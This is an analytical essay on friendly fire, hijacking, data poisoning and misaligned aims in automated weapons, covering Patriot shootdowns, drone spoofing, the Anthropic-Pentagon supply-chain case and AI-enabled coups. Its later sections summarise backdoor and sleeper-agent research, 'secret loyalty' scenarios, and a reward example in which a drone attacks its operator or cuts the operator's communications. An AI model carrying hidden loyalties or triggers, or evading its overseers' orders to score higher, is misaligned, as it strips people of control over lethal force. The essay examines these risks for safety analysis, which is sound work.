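Patriot is a ground-based missile system whose main task during the invasion of Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles. A battery could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. Patriot's software misclassified two of its targets.

The first was a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait late on 22 March 2003. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), as the jet began its descent, its flight path met the battery computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. The battery sent an IFF query and got no answer. The screen showed a missile heading straight for the battery's crew, who fired and killed both airmen.

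Several safeguards had failed at once. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a loss of power that set off no warning in the cockpit. The battery could check for the encrypted code but had not loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and a poor view of the wider airspace. The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, and the British board of inquiry thought they should have been much narrower and based on what Iraq had.

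The software classified the Tornado, but the crew decided whether to fire and had about a minute to do so. The board concluded that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the crew had complied with the rules of engagement, and their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. FlightGlobal, citing a US Central Command report, adds that the operators were newly trained and monitoring up to 50 tracks at the time.

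On 2 April a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over southern Iraq and killed the pilot, who had seen the missile coming and tried to dodge it, according to Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*. This time the software had classified the jet as a ballistic missile. Less is public about the crew's decisions, so it is harder to say what they could have done. They might have had reason to doubt the classification, because the fault was not new. The Register (2004) quotes a CBS report on a Patriot unit whose screens showed missiles that did not exist and labelled American aircraft as incoming missiles. Separately, an American pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it. Commanders then barred crews from using the fully automatic mode.

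The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, cautioned that there was often too little data to establish exact causes, but it identified three shortfalls. The encrypted IFF had performed very badly, as it had in many exercises. Air-defence systems did not share information nearly as well as people assumed. Patriot operated largely automatically and its crews were trained to trust the software, an approach better suited to a heavy missile attack than to the war they were fighting. The board wanted operators to have more control.

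Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, an Army Research Laboratory report, traced the problem back further. Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but developers had not fully fixed this, and the warnings were not included in training. Patriot had also gradually changed from a weapon that crews operated into one that they supervised, but the Army had not trained them to supervise it. Drills rewarded mastery of routines, and the crews who were supposed to check the software had learned to agree with it.

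These are the clearest cases in which official investigators partly blamed automated targeting. They also blamed radios, procedures and training, and the Tornado would probably have survived if any one of several other things had worked.

### Why a rare error can kill so many friends

Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, almost certainly succeeding each time, and it harmed very few of the friendly aircraft flying. But Hawley reports that two of the 11 engagements by American batteries, or 18%, hit friendly aircraft.

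The explanation is that friendly aircraft far outnumbered hostile ones. Suppose 4,000 friendly aircraft fly past a weapon for each hostile one, and the weapon wrongly engages one friend in 10,000 and correctly engages 90% of enemies. For each hostile aircraft, it will engage an average of 4,000 × 1/10,000 = 0.4 friends and 0.9 enemies. Friends therefore make up 0.4 of every 1.3 engagements, or about 31%, even though the weapon spares 99.99% of the friends that fly past.

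Better detection hardly helps. If the weapon engaged every enemy, the share would only fall to 29%. What matters is the false-alarm rate and the ratio of friends to enemies:

| Friendly aircraft per hostile one | Share of engagements that hit friends, 1 false alarm in 10,000 | Same share, 1 false alarm in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.001% |
| 100 | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 1.1% |
| 4,000 | 31% | 4.3% |
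| 10,000 | 53% | 10% |

The ratio of 4,000 to 1 is realistic. The Defense Science Board used it for Iraq, where coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, compared with those nine missiles, which is nearer 4,600 to 1. Two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000, half the false-alarm rate in the example, and Patriot missed no missiles, so the actual share, two of 11 engagements, was lower than 31%. With so few engagements, though, chance affects the share a good deal. One more accident would have made it 25%, and one fewer 10%.

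The board also noted that, with 60 batteries in the field, Patriots could have detected friendly aircraft millions of times. Patriot and its crews may have been wrong in fewer than one in a million of those sightings. That error rate would be hard for any classifier to achieve, but it was still too high.

The same weapon can therefore be safe in one war and dangerous in another. If a large enemy air force attacks and friendly aircraft stay out of the way, the ratio is close to the top of the table and automatic fire shoots down few of them. For the side that controls the sky, the ratio is at the bottom. An army that is winning, with many of its own vehicles and few enemies left, needs automatic weapons less than an army under heavy attack and is in more danger from its own.

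### Friendly fire since 2024

On the night of 21 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at American F/A-18s returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. One hit a jet, whose two crew members ejected and survived. The other passed one or two plane-lengths behind a second jet. The ship had been defending against Houthi drones and missiles, and its crew mistook the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles.

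*Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) describes a Navy investigation that found weeks of failures in IFF and in Link 16, the data network between ships and aircraft. The crew wrongly believed that both were working and that all friendly aircraft had landed, and the two jets appeared as "unknown". According to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the Navy held the captain responsible and called the decision to fire "neither responsible nor prudent". Faulty automated identification contributed, but a person decided to fire, and investigators thought he had enough information to make a better decision.

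On 2 March 2026, during the war with Iran, three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait. All six crew members survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences, which many people took to mean a Patriot battery. New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) drew a lesson about AI weapons but noted that nobody yet knew whether software or people were to blame.

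Later reporting suggests that a pilot shot down the F-15Es. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reports that people familiar with the episode suspected at least one Kuwaiti fighter, and the Wall Street Journal, as quoted by EurAsian Times (2026), reported that one pilot had launched three missiles. A former US Air Force pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the normal procedure is to query the other aircraft's IFF and, without a friendly answer, to go and look at it. It is unclear whether the F-15Es had their transponders on. Nothing published shows that automation was at fault.

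An American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026, and another American fighter was thought to be responsible (Gordon, 2026, *Friendly Fire Believed Responsible for Downed F-16 Near Iran*). Central Command said in a preliminary assessment that the pilot ejected because of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*). The full investigation continues. Abraham (2026, *Iran war*) counts at least four American fighters lost to apparent friendly fire in the conflict.

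Autonomy contributed more directly to accidents in the US Navy's drone-boat trials off California in 2025. In one, a boat stalled and another ran into it. In another, a drone boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the boat towing it. According to accounts of the trials, a mixture of software faults and human error was responsible. These were failures of control, closer to the Lohatla gun's failure than to Patriot's, because neither boat had mistaken anyone for an enemy.

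Friendly fire has been fairly common recently, and it shows that the identification equipment intelligent weapons would rely on still fails in combat. It is not evidence that such weapons are already shooting down their own side's aircraft.

### What trained software changes

Patriot's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were too broad, and the British board could identify the problem because engineers had written the criteria down. A trained model has no such written rule to tighten, and it still labels objects unlike any of its training examples, sometimes with a high score. For example, a model trained on photographs of tanks as they leave the factory might have to classify friendly tanks with home-made anti-drone cages and logs strapped to their sides. Crews make changes like these within weeks, probably faster than developers can collect new pictures.

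Copies of a model also share its mistakes. A thousand drones with identical software may all misjudge the same truck in the same way, which two tired gunners will rarely do. This is called a correlated failure, and an average error rate can hide it. Suppose a model is right about every friendly vehicle except those with a new type of antenna, which one vehicle in 10,000 carries. Its false-alarm rate is one in 10,000, the same as in the calculation above. If the army then fits the antenna to a whole brigade, the drones will treat every vehicle in it as hostile.

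Conventional software has already had a similar problem. A Navy officer told The War Zone that the IFF fault on the Gettysburg was "not just a cruiser issue" and existed "across the board". The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in the Aegis combat system. The shared fault left crews without good information, but in an autonomous weapon such a fault could directly affect the decision to fire.

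Crews also have little time to prevent these mistakes. The Patriot crew had about a minute for one decision while watching up to 50 tracks, or little more than a second per track if they had divided their attention equally. The Gettysburg fired both missiles within about a minute, but Seck reports that the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report. A supervisor who needs five minutes to understand what is happening cannot protect the second aircraft or any others fired on in that time. Faster weapons will make this worse unless they need approval before firing.

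### Whether people do any better

People have long shot their own side too. New Lines Magazine mentions estimates that friendly fire accounts for up to 20% of wartime casualties, and historically people aimed most of those weapons. The Public Accounts Committee's *Twenty-First Report* records two British cases from the same weeks as the Patriot shootdowns. On 25 March 2003, one Challenger 2 tank fired on another outside Basra and killed two soldiers. Three days later, an American A-10 attack aircraft killed a British soldier in a combat vehicle. Together, these two incidents killed three people, as many as the Patriot shootdowns did.

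There are good reasons to think that machines could hit their own side less often than soldiers do. Asia Times summarises supporters' arguments, including that autonomous weapons do not suffer from stress or emotion and may make fewer mistakes. A drone can also hold its fire when a target's identity is uncertain, because nobody on board will die if the target turns out to be hostile. If a weapon that fires without human approval hit fewer friendly troops than soldiers do in the same conditions, requiring approval would lead to more deaths.

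However, nobody has shown this for a real battlefield. The death tolls from 2003 are not enough, because a fair comparison also requires the number of friendly forces each weapon encountered and could have shot. Results from one setting may also not apply in another. Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, but thinks they cannot replace human judgement in close combat on the ground, even with more data and computing power. The difficulty is real today, but his prediction that it is permanent seems too confident given how quickly AI has improved.

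In August 2009, Ramos was commanding a Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, many hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised the team to fire, and they wounded two Rangers. People made this mistake despite several apparent confirmations, perhaps because the intercepts had led everyone to expect the enemy. Ramos thinks software that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have prevented it, but he would still leave the decision to a person.

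The arithmetic supports a second check of this kind, whether a person or a machine does it. In the example with 4,000 friends for each enemy, a checker who stops nine out of ten mistaken attacks, without stopping any correct ones, reduces the share of attacks that hit friends from 31% to about 4%. But this only works if the checker can notice errors that the first system missed. The Patriot crew saw the same silent transponder as their computer and the missile symbol it had produced, and they had no good link to anyone with a different view. A more cautious operator might have waited a few more seconds before firing on the Tornado, and a working link to battalion headquarters would have given that operator a reason to use the time to check the target.

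## Weapons taken over by an enemy, a supplier or a faction

A weapon that someone else has taken over may have perfectly working sensors and guidance and still attack a target its owners did not choose. An enemy can take over a weapon during a battle by interfering with the signals it depends on, or years earlier by tampering with the data its software learns from. A supplier could do it through the software it wrote, and a faction within the state may already have the passwords.

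### Radio links and satellite navigation

A remotely flown drone receives its pilot's commands over a radio link and usually finds its position by satellite navigation. Interfering with these signals can have very different effects, though people tend to call all of it "hacking". Jamming drowns a signal in noise, so the drone does whatever its makers programmed it to do when that signal is lost. Spoofing replaces a navigation signal with a false one, so the receiver calculates the wrong position and the autopilot steers by it. Seizing the control link means sending commands that the drone accepts as its pilot's own, and only this gives the attacker direct control.

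Intercepting a weapon's signals is easier than taking control of it. In 2009 the Wall Street Journal reported that militants in Iraq had used software that cost about $26 to record video from American Predator drones, which was possible because the video was unencrypted. There was no sign that they could fly the aircraft.

Spoofing works against civilian equipment. In June 2012, Todd Humphreys and his students at the University of Texas at Austin demonstrated it to American officials on a small helicopter drone. False signals indicated that the hovering drone was climbing, so its autopilot made it descend, and a safety pilot had to take over. Military receivers can use encrypted signals, which are much harder to imitate.

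### Iran's capture of an RQ-170

In December 2011, Iran announced it had brought down an American RQ-170, an unarmed stealth surveillance drone. State television then showed the aircraft almost intact. NATO's command in Afghanistan said operators had lost control of a drone over the west of that country, and American officials blamed a malfunction.

An Iranian engineer gave the Christian Science Monitor a different account that month. He said Iranian specialists had jammed the drone's control link, which left it flying on autopilot. By his account, they then fed it false satellite positions until it landed in Iran as if it were at its base in Afghanistan. He said its underside was damaged because the two places differed slightly in elevation.

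The drone's condition fits the engineer's account, since aircraft that fail in flight seldom land intact. But a stable aircraft that lost power and glided down might also survive. The account also requires the Iranians to have overcome encrypted navigation and probably inertial instruments, which track an aircraft's motion without any outside signal. Neither government has published flight records that would show what happened. Iran had reason to exaggerate its skill, and the United States had reason to play it down. Some Iranian interference seems plausible, but a guided landing remains unproven.

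Even by Iran's account, the RQ-170 was not used against its own side, because it carried no weapons and Iran kept it as a trophy and a source of designs. In February 2018, Israel shot down an Iranian drone that Israeli officials described as a copy of the RQ-170.

### Drone takeovers in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine offers many more cases, most of which involve satellite navigation. Russia's Shahed attack drones generally fly to coordinates that their crews enter before launch, so spoofing, which feeds them false positions, can send them off course. The Ukrainian air force reported that Russia launched 188 drones on the night of 25 November 2024. It said it shot down 76, lost track of about 95, and saw five head for Belarus. Some of the lost drones were probably cheap decoys that ran out of fuel, and others may have broken down, so spoofing doesn't explain all the losses.

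The armed forces of Belarus, a Russian ally, said in September 2024 that they had destroyed several drones that crossed the border. An armed Russian drone over Belarus comes close to turning on its own side. However, spoofing that diverts a drone from its target does not direct it to a new one. Aiming an enemy's drone at a particular building would require much finer control over its path, and no public evidence shows that the Russian or Ukrainian army can do this routinely.

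Reports of units seizing a small drone through its control link and landing it are harder to check, because they usually come from one of the armies or from companies that sell the equipment. In spring 2025, Russian social media accounts said that some captured Ukrainian drones contained malware that could damage the equipment of anyone who tried to reprogram them, or let Ukrainians take over a drone after Russians had put it back into service. If this is accurate, the Ukrainians had planted a backdoor in their own weapons in case the enemy reused them.

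Both armies now rely less on outside signals. Some drones trail a fibre-optic cable instead of using radio, and others carry software that completes an attack if the link fails. This software gives an enemy fewer signals to interfere with, but it may also leave the owner without a link to recall the drone. The enemy can then only try to influence what the software has learned.

### Poisoned training data and backdoors

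Anyone who can change the examples a model learns from can change what it learns. Armed forces struggle to keep all of these examples free of tampering. Footage from the front shows vehicles that the enemy painted and positioned, and general-purpose models learn from text on the open internet, where anyone can publish.

Crude poisoning makes a model less accurate, so testers should notice it. A backdoor is more dangerous because the model works well until the chosen signal appears. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg demonstrated this in *BadNets* (2017) with software that reads road signs. They added mislabelled pictures of stop signs with small stickers to the training data. The model read ordinary signs about as well as one trained on clean data, but when the researchers put a yellow sticky note on a real stop sign near their office, it classified the sign as a speed limit. In a weapon, the signal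 might be a mark on a roof that makes the model classify a friendly headquarters as a missile launcher, or the reverse.

An attacker may not need to control much of the training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly et al., 2025) found that about 250 planted documents could backdoor language models of very different sizes, even though the larger ones trained on far more clean text. The backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, and more complicated behaviour might take more documents.

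Further training doesn't reliably remove a backdoor. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training and was most persistent in the largest models.

Two findings from late 2026 make the defender's position look worse. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., 2026) reports that an AI model could write training data that passed a safety screen and still made a small research model misaligned. *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke et al., 2026) reports that, in small models, poisoned data with little effect by itself can create a hidden backdoor once someone adds clean, contrasting data.

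Testing a weapon before use can reveal ordinary faults but miss a backdoor, a hidden flaw triggered by a particular signal. If a drone has an ordinary fault that strikes at random once in 1,000 engagements, 10,000 realistic trials will almost certainly reveal it. If the drone instead has a backdoor whose signal would turn up by chance in one trial in a million, the same 10,000 trials have only about a 1% chance of including the signal. In war, however, the enemy decides how often the signal appears and can show it to every drone at once.

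These experiments used research models, not weapons, and nobody has publicly documented a poisoned weapon in service. An attacker would have to get data into a particular military training set and guess how engineers would later filter it. A supplier has a much easier task because it assembles the training set itself.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

An enemy can also become the supplier. In September 2024, thousands of pagers that Hezbollah had bought exploded across Lebanon. Israeli intelligence had hidden explosives in them before delivery. American law lets the Pentagon exclude suppliers that might similarly sabotage its computer systems. In 2026, the Pentagon used that power against Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude.

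According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. Anthropic received a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms had always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

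In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead, and Secretary Pete Hegseth's January 2026 memorandum extended this demand to all AI contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. On surveillance, Anthropic said existing law did not anticipate what AI makes possible. Amodei also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

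Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, which would treat it as essential to national security and compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation, which he formalised on 3 March. He based the designation on two laws, and Anthropic (2026) noted in its appeal brief that challenges to them went to different courts.

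Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, made the official case for the designation in a four-page memorandum. He wrote that Anthropic might try to disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation, and that the department would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party". He also complained that someone at Anthropic had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation. Media reports in the court record linked this to the capture of Venezuela's president in January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Before the designation, Amodei had told the department that Anthropic did not object to that use of Claude.

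The evidence contradicted Michael's fear of a shutdown in mid-operation. Anthropic handed over a finished model that ran on systems the company could not access, so it could not alter the model, switch it off or read what military users typed. To update the model, Anthropic had to train a complete replacement, which the department and its cloud providers tested before deciding whether to deploy it. The contract prohibited two uses, but Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing those prohibitions.

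The government's lawyers changed their argument as this became clear. On 17 March, Michael declared that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later he discussed only the risk from new versions. By the summer the government was calling the threat "model poisoning", meaning Anthropic might deliver a new version that it had secretly corrupted. It said real-time access was not its true concern.

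On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on almost all its claims. She found it undisputed that the company had no access to deployed models. The government had also conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. The government still claimed that it could not trust this particular company, but Lin found no basis for that beyond Anthropic's stubbornness in negotiations and its public criticism. The law concerned an "adversary" who might commit sabotage, which she took to mean covert acts and not an open disagreement about a contract. She concluded that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its speech. The government's conduct also did not suggest that it really feared a saboteur. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they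 were "very close" to a deal.

Lin's reasoning is reassuring about Anthropic but less so about suppliers in general. She observed that many defence technology companies could try to slip unwanted functions into an update without detection. Joel Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the government, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty commanders face when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful military uses.

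The federal appeals court in Washington ruled the other way on 25 September, by two votes to one. It applied the second law, from 2018, which defines risk more broadly. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, read this law as covering any person who might "manipulate" a product to deny its function. In their view, Bot Mutiny reports, the test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". They accepted that the company probably meant well. Anthropic argued that it had no back door or kill switch. The judges replied that it shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the department could not keep using old versions for ever.

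The majority also noted that restrictions in Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). One such case, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, involved the ordinary commercial model, and Lin had found no sign of malice or negligence in it. The majority thought a refusal could be dangerous without being malicious. Katsas wrote of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). He found that Hegseth had acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term, not because of its views on regulating AI.

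Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Because the 2018 law lists "manipulate" alongside sabotage and the malicious introduction of unwanted functions, she thought the word covered only deliberately subversive and deceptive acts, not a contractor openly enforcing its terms. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The disagreement between the courts is mostly legal. The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law, and neither court found that Anthropic had sabotaged anything. They did draw different lessons from the technology's opacity. Lin reasoned that it cannot justify singling out one supplier, because every such model is a black box. Rao had called Claude "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May as a reason for letting the government be careful, according to Bloomberg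 Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Both points seem right. A buyer that cannot tell what a model will do by inspecting it has to trust the supplier to some extent, and this would still be true if it changed suppliers.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Its petition argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Frazier (2026) supported a rehearing in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticising the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had explained what threats it had in mind. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the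 full court would probably grant it, because the court had reversed several earlier panels that sided with the executive. Of the two designations, only the one under the 2018 law stands for now.

### Allies and the F-35

America's allies have similar fears about the American government. Many of them fly or have ordered the F-35, an American fighter. In March 2025, after the United States suspended military aid and intelligence support for Ukraine, European politicians began to ask whether the Americans could disable their jets remotely. Rasmus Jarlov, who chaired the Danish parliament's defence committee, wrote that he regretted his part in choosing the F-35. He wrote that he could imagine the United States demanding Greenland and threatening to disable Denmark's weapons if it refused.

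The Pentagon office that runs the programme replied that the F-35 has no kill switch, and Belgium's chief of defence said that it was not a remote-controlled aircraft. Nobody has produced evidence to the contrary. A spokesman for the German defence company Hensoldt thought a kill switch was more than a rumour, but pointed out that the United States would not need one. The jets depend on American spare parts, maintenance software and mission data, the files that help an F-35 recognise enemy radars. An air force that lost this support could fly for a while, but its jets would become less able to identify the radars tracking them. In February 2026 the Dutch state secretary for defence, Gijs Tuinman, suggested that users could "jailbreak" the software like an iPhone's if necessary, but they would still need spare parts.

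In both the F-35 and Claude cases, the supplier's real influence comes from what it delivers next, not from the hidden switch that people commonly fear. The F-35 probably gives its supplier more influence, because a jet wears out, unlike a copy of a model. A model can still become obsolete, which is why the appeals court dismissed the idea of keeping an old one. Ross Douthat extends the worry to whole economies in The Straits Times' *American AI dominance is going to create new issues for sovereignty* (2026). He expects the American government to control the on-off switch if other countries come to depend on American models.

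When a supplier withdraws support, an ally may lose the use of its fighters, but the grounded aircraft do not turn on anyone and the ally can see what has happened. A corrupted update could do more harm, because it might leave the weapon flying and change what it attacks. Nobody has shown that the United States has sent an ally such an update, and doing so once would probably end its arms exports.

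### Secret loyalties

The person who redirects a weapon may also belong to the government that owns it. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar use the term "secret loyalty" for an AI system's hidden allegiance to one person or a small group. Insiders could create one without breaking into the system. The head of an AI company might have engineers, or AI systems doing their work, build the loyalty into a model before the army buys it. A senior official with enough access could do the same later.

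Davidson and colleagues worry particularly about the period when AI systems do most AI research. A secretly loyal model could then pass its loyalty on to the models it helps to build, and few people would be in a position to notice. Several armed services might unknowingly buy systems descended from the same model. The conspirators would not need to control the whole army. Davidson and colleagues point out that a few battalions were enough in some past coups, when the rest of the army stayed out of it.

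They also describe a head of state openly replacing soldiers with machines that obey him personally. This requires only a legal order and an institution too weak to object.

Coups need many people to carry out orders, and some of them refuse. A faction that controls intelligent weapons would remove this check, which has worked in the past. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow wanted the KGB's Alpha unit to storm the Russian parliament building, but its officers refused and the coup collapsed. In South Korea, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on 3 December 2024 and sent troops to the National Assembly, where many of them moved slowly and avoided using force. Members got in and voted within hours to end martial law. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office, it credited the resistance of citizens and the passive conduct of soldiers and police with making the quick vote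 possible.

Plots that need many helpers are also hard to hide. If each person who knows of a plot independently has a 2% chance of exposing it, a plot involving 100 officers has about a 13% chance of staying secret (0.98^100), compared with about 90% for a plot involving five people. The 2% is invented, but any similar figure would make a small plot far more likely to stay secret than a large one.

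*AI-Enabled Coups* is an argument about future systems, and there is no publicly known case of a secret loyalty in a deployed model. The backdoor experiments show that hidden behaviours are possible, but not that anyone can yet build a model that recognises when a coup would help its master and works competently towards one over months. A fixed signal that makes a swarm obey a second commander would be much simpler to build and might be enough.

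### The guardianship dilemma

Rulers faced this problem long before software existed. A force strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to overthrow him, but weakening it may leave him unprotected. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma. They usually conclude that a ruler who faces a dangerous enemy has to build a strong army and so runs a greater risk of a coup.

*The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015) argues that this conclusion is wrong. An army that overthrows the ruler still has to deal with the enemy outside, so a strong external threat makes a coup less attractive.

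A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this works. If the state survives, ruling it is worth 1 to the generals and the reward for loyal service is worth 0.5. If it falls, they get nothing either way. A coup succeeds 60% of the time, and failed plotters get nothing. Against a weak enemy, the state has a 95% chance of surviving if the army stays loyal and a 90% chance after a coup. The generals expect 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 from a coup and 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475 from loyalty, so they rebel. Against a strong enemy, the chances of survival fall to 60% with a loyal army and 30% after a coup. A coup is now worth 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 and loyalty 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so they stay loyal.

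The ruler can also secure the generals' loyalty by raising the reward, to about 0.57 in the first case. Against the strong enemy, anything above 0.3 is enough. But the generals know more about the enemy than he does. If he thinks it is strong and offers 0.4 when they know it is weak, they will overthrow him. McMahon and Slantchev conclude that coups come from uncertainty about the threat, not from the threat itself.

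The comparison with machines is close in some respects. A swarm that can defeat a foreign army can probably defeat the presidential guard. A faction that seizes power with drones will still have to face the foreign enemy, so its leaders should make much the same calculation as the generals. The gap in knowledge may even grow, because the few people who run the command software will see the battlefield in more detail than the government does.

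A ruler cannot keep a drone loyal with pay or promotion. Whoever controls its training, updates and passwords controls the drone, so the ruler has to watch those people instead. McMahon and Slantchev argue that a government in great danger can rely on its generals more than usual, because generals who overthrew it would have to fight the foreign enemy next. That reasoning fails if the enemy planted a backdoor in the drone, since the enemy wants the state to lose. A government in great danger should probably rely on its software less than usual, because a dangerous enemy has both the motive and the means to corrupt it.

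Coups are also difficult to coordinate. Naunihal Singh argues in *Seizing Power* (2014) that most officers want to end up on the winning side, so each tries to guess what the others will do, and plotters succeed by making victory look certain. Copies of the same software do not have this problem. Rulers have traditionally guarded against coups by keeping rival forces, such as a palace guard separate from the army, but this gives little protection if both forces run the same model.

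Machines also have some advantages over generals. Engineers can put a copy of a model through thousands of staged coups and restore an earlier version if they dislike the results, which no ruler can do with a general. The tests may miss a well-hidden signal, but a general's private conversations are also hard to check. If the people who control it are dependable, a machine without ambitions of its own could in principle be more dependable than any army in history.

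Designers could also try to restore the soldier's refusal by training weapons to reject unlawful orders. A cautious public would want this protection against a coup, but a cautious commander would worry, as the appeals court's majority did, that constraints in a model might make an important operation fail. A contract for "any lawful use" would still let a supplier train a model to refuse to attack parliament, because such an attack is unlawful. But the model would have to recognise what it was being asked to do. An order to secure a government building against armed intruders, with valid codes from the proper headquarters, may look much the same during a coup as during a terrorist attack.

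## Weapons that pursue aims of their own

A weapon that has learned an aim its owners did not intend can work against them even if nobody has hijacked it and it identifies every target correctly. No weapon in service is publicly known to have done this. The usual example, a story about a drone, describes events that never happened.

### The drone that attacked its operator

In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a Royal Aeronautical Society summit about a drone whose task was to destroy surface-to-air missile sites. A human operator gave the final go or no-go on each target. As PolitiFact recounts the talk, training had reinforced the drone's preference for destroying missiles, so it responded to a "no-go" by attacking the operator. After further training not to kill the operator, it destroyed the operator's communication tower.

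None of this happened, even in a simulation. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* quotes a notice that the society added on 2 June. Hamilton admitted that he "mis-spoke", and said that the story was a "thought experiment" from outside the military and that the Air Force had never run such an experiment. The story is therefore not evidence about any real system, but it shows how a badly specified reward could go wrong.

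In reinforcement learning, an algorithm scores what a system does and adjusts the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Suppose a drone earns one point for each missile site it destroys. There are ten sites, and the operator forbids attacks on three of them. An obedient drone earns 7 points, and one that kills the operator and destroys all ten sites earns 10. If the designers deduct 5 points for killing the operator, that plan earns only 5, but the drone can still earn 10 by first destroying the tower that transmits the operator's orders. The designers can also deduct points for destroying the tower or a relay aircraft, but they have to think of every way the drone could stop an order from arriving.

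Alternatively, they could award a point for each attack the drone calls off on the operator's order. The drone then earns 10 points whether or not it obeys, so it gains nothing by silencing the operator. But if calling off an attack earns even slightly more than a hit, the drone scores highest by proposing targets that the operator is sure to refuse.

The story also requires the drone to treat silence as permission to strike. If it needed a "yes" before each strike, it could earn no points after destroying the tower. The drone must also be able to link the tower to the orders it receives. It could learn this link by trial and error only if its training included a tower it could hit. Otherwise it would need a broad understanding of how armies work, which software that labels tanks in camera images lacks.

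### Aims that nobody intended

Real examples of bad rewards come from much simpler settings. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an agent whose reward depended on how few unwatered tomatoes were visible. It put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. Another agent was supposed to stack a red toy brick on a blue one, but was rewarded for the height of the red brick's top when it let go. It stood the red brick on end and let it fall.

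Even with a sound reward, a system can learn the wrong aim, because different aims can produce the same behaviour in training. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. One agent trained to open chests with keys also learned to pursue the keys themselves. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests.

In a military version, a swarm might train in exercises where only the enemy uses radio jammers. It could learn to attack all jammers and still score perfectly until its own army switched one on. The swarm would attack that jammer even if told it was friendly, so the failure would not be a case of mistaken identity.

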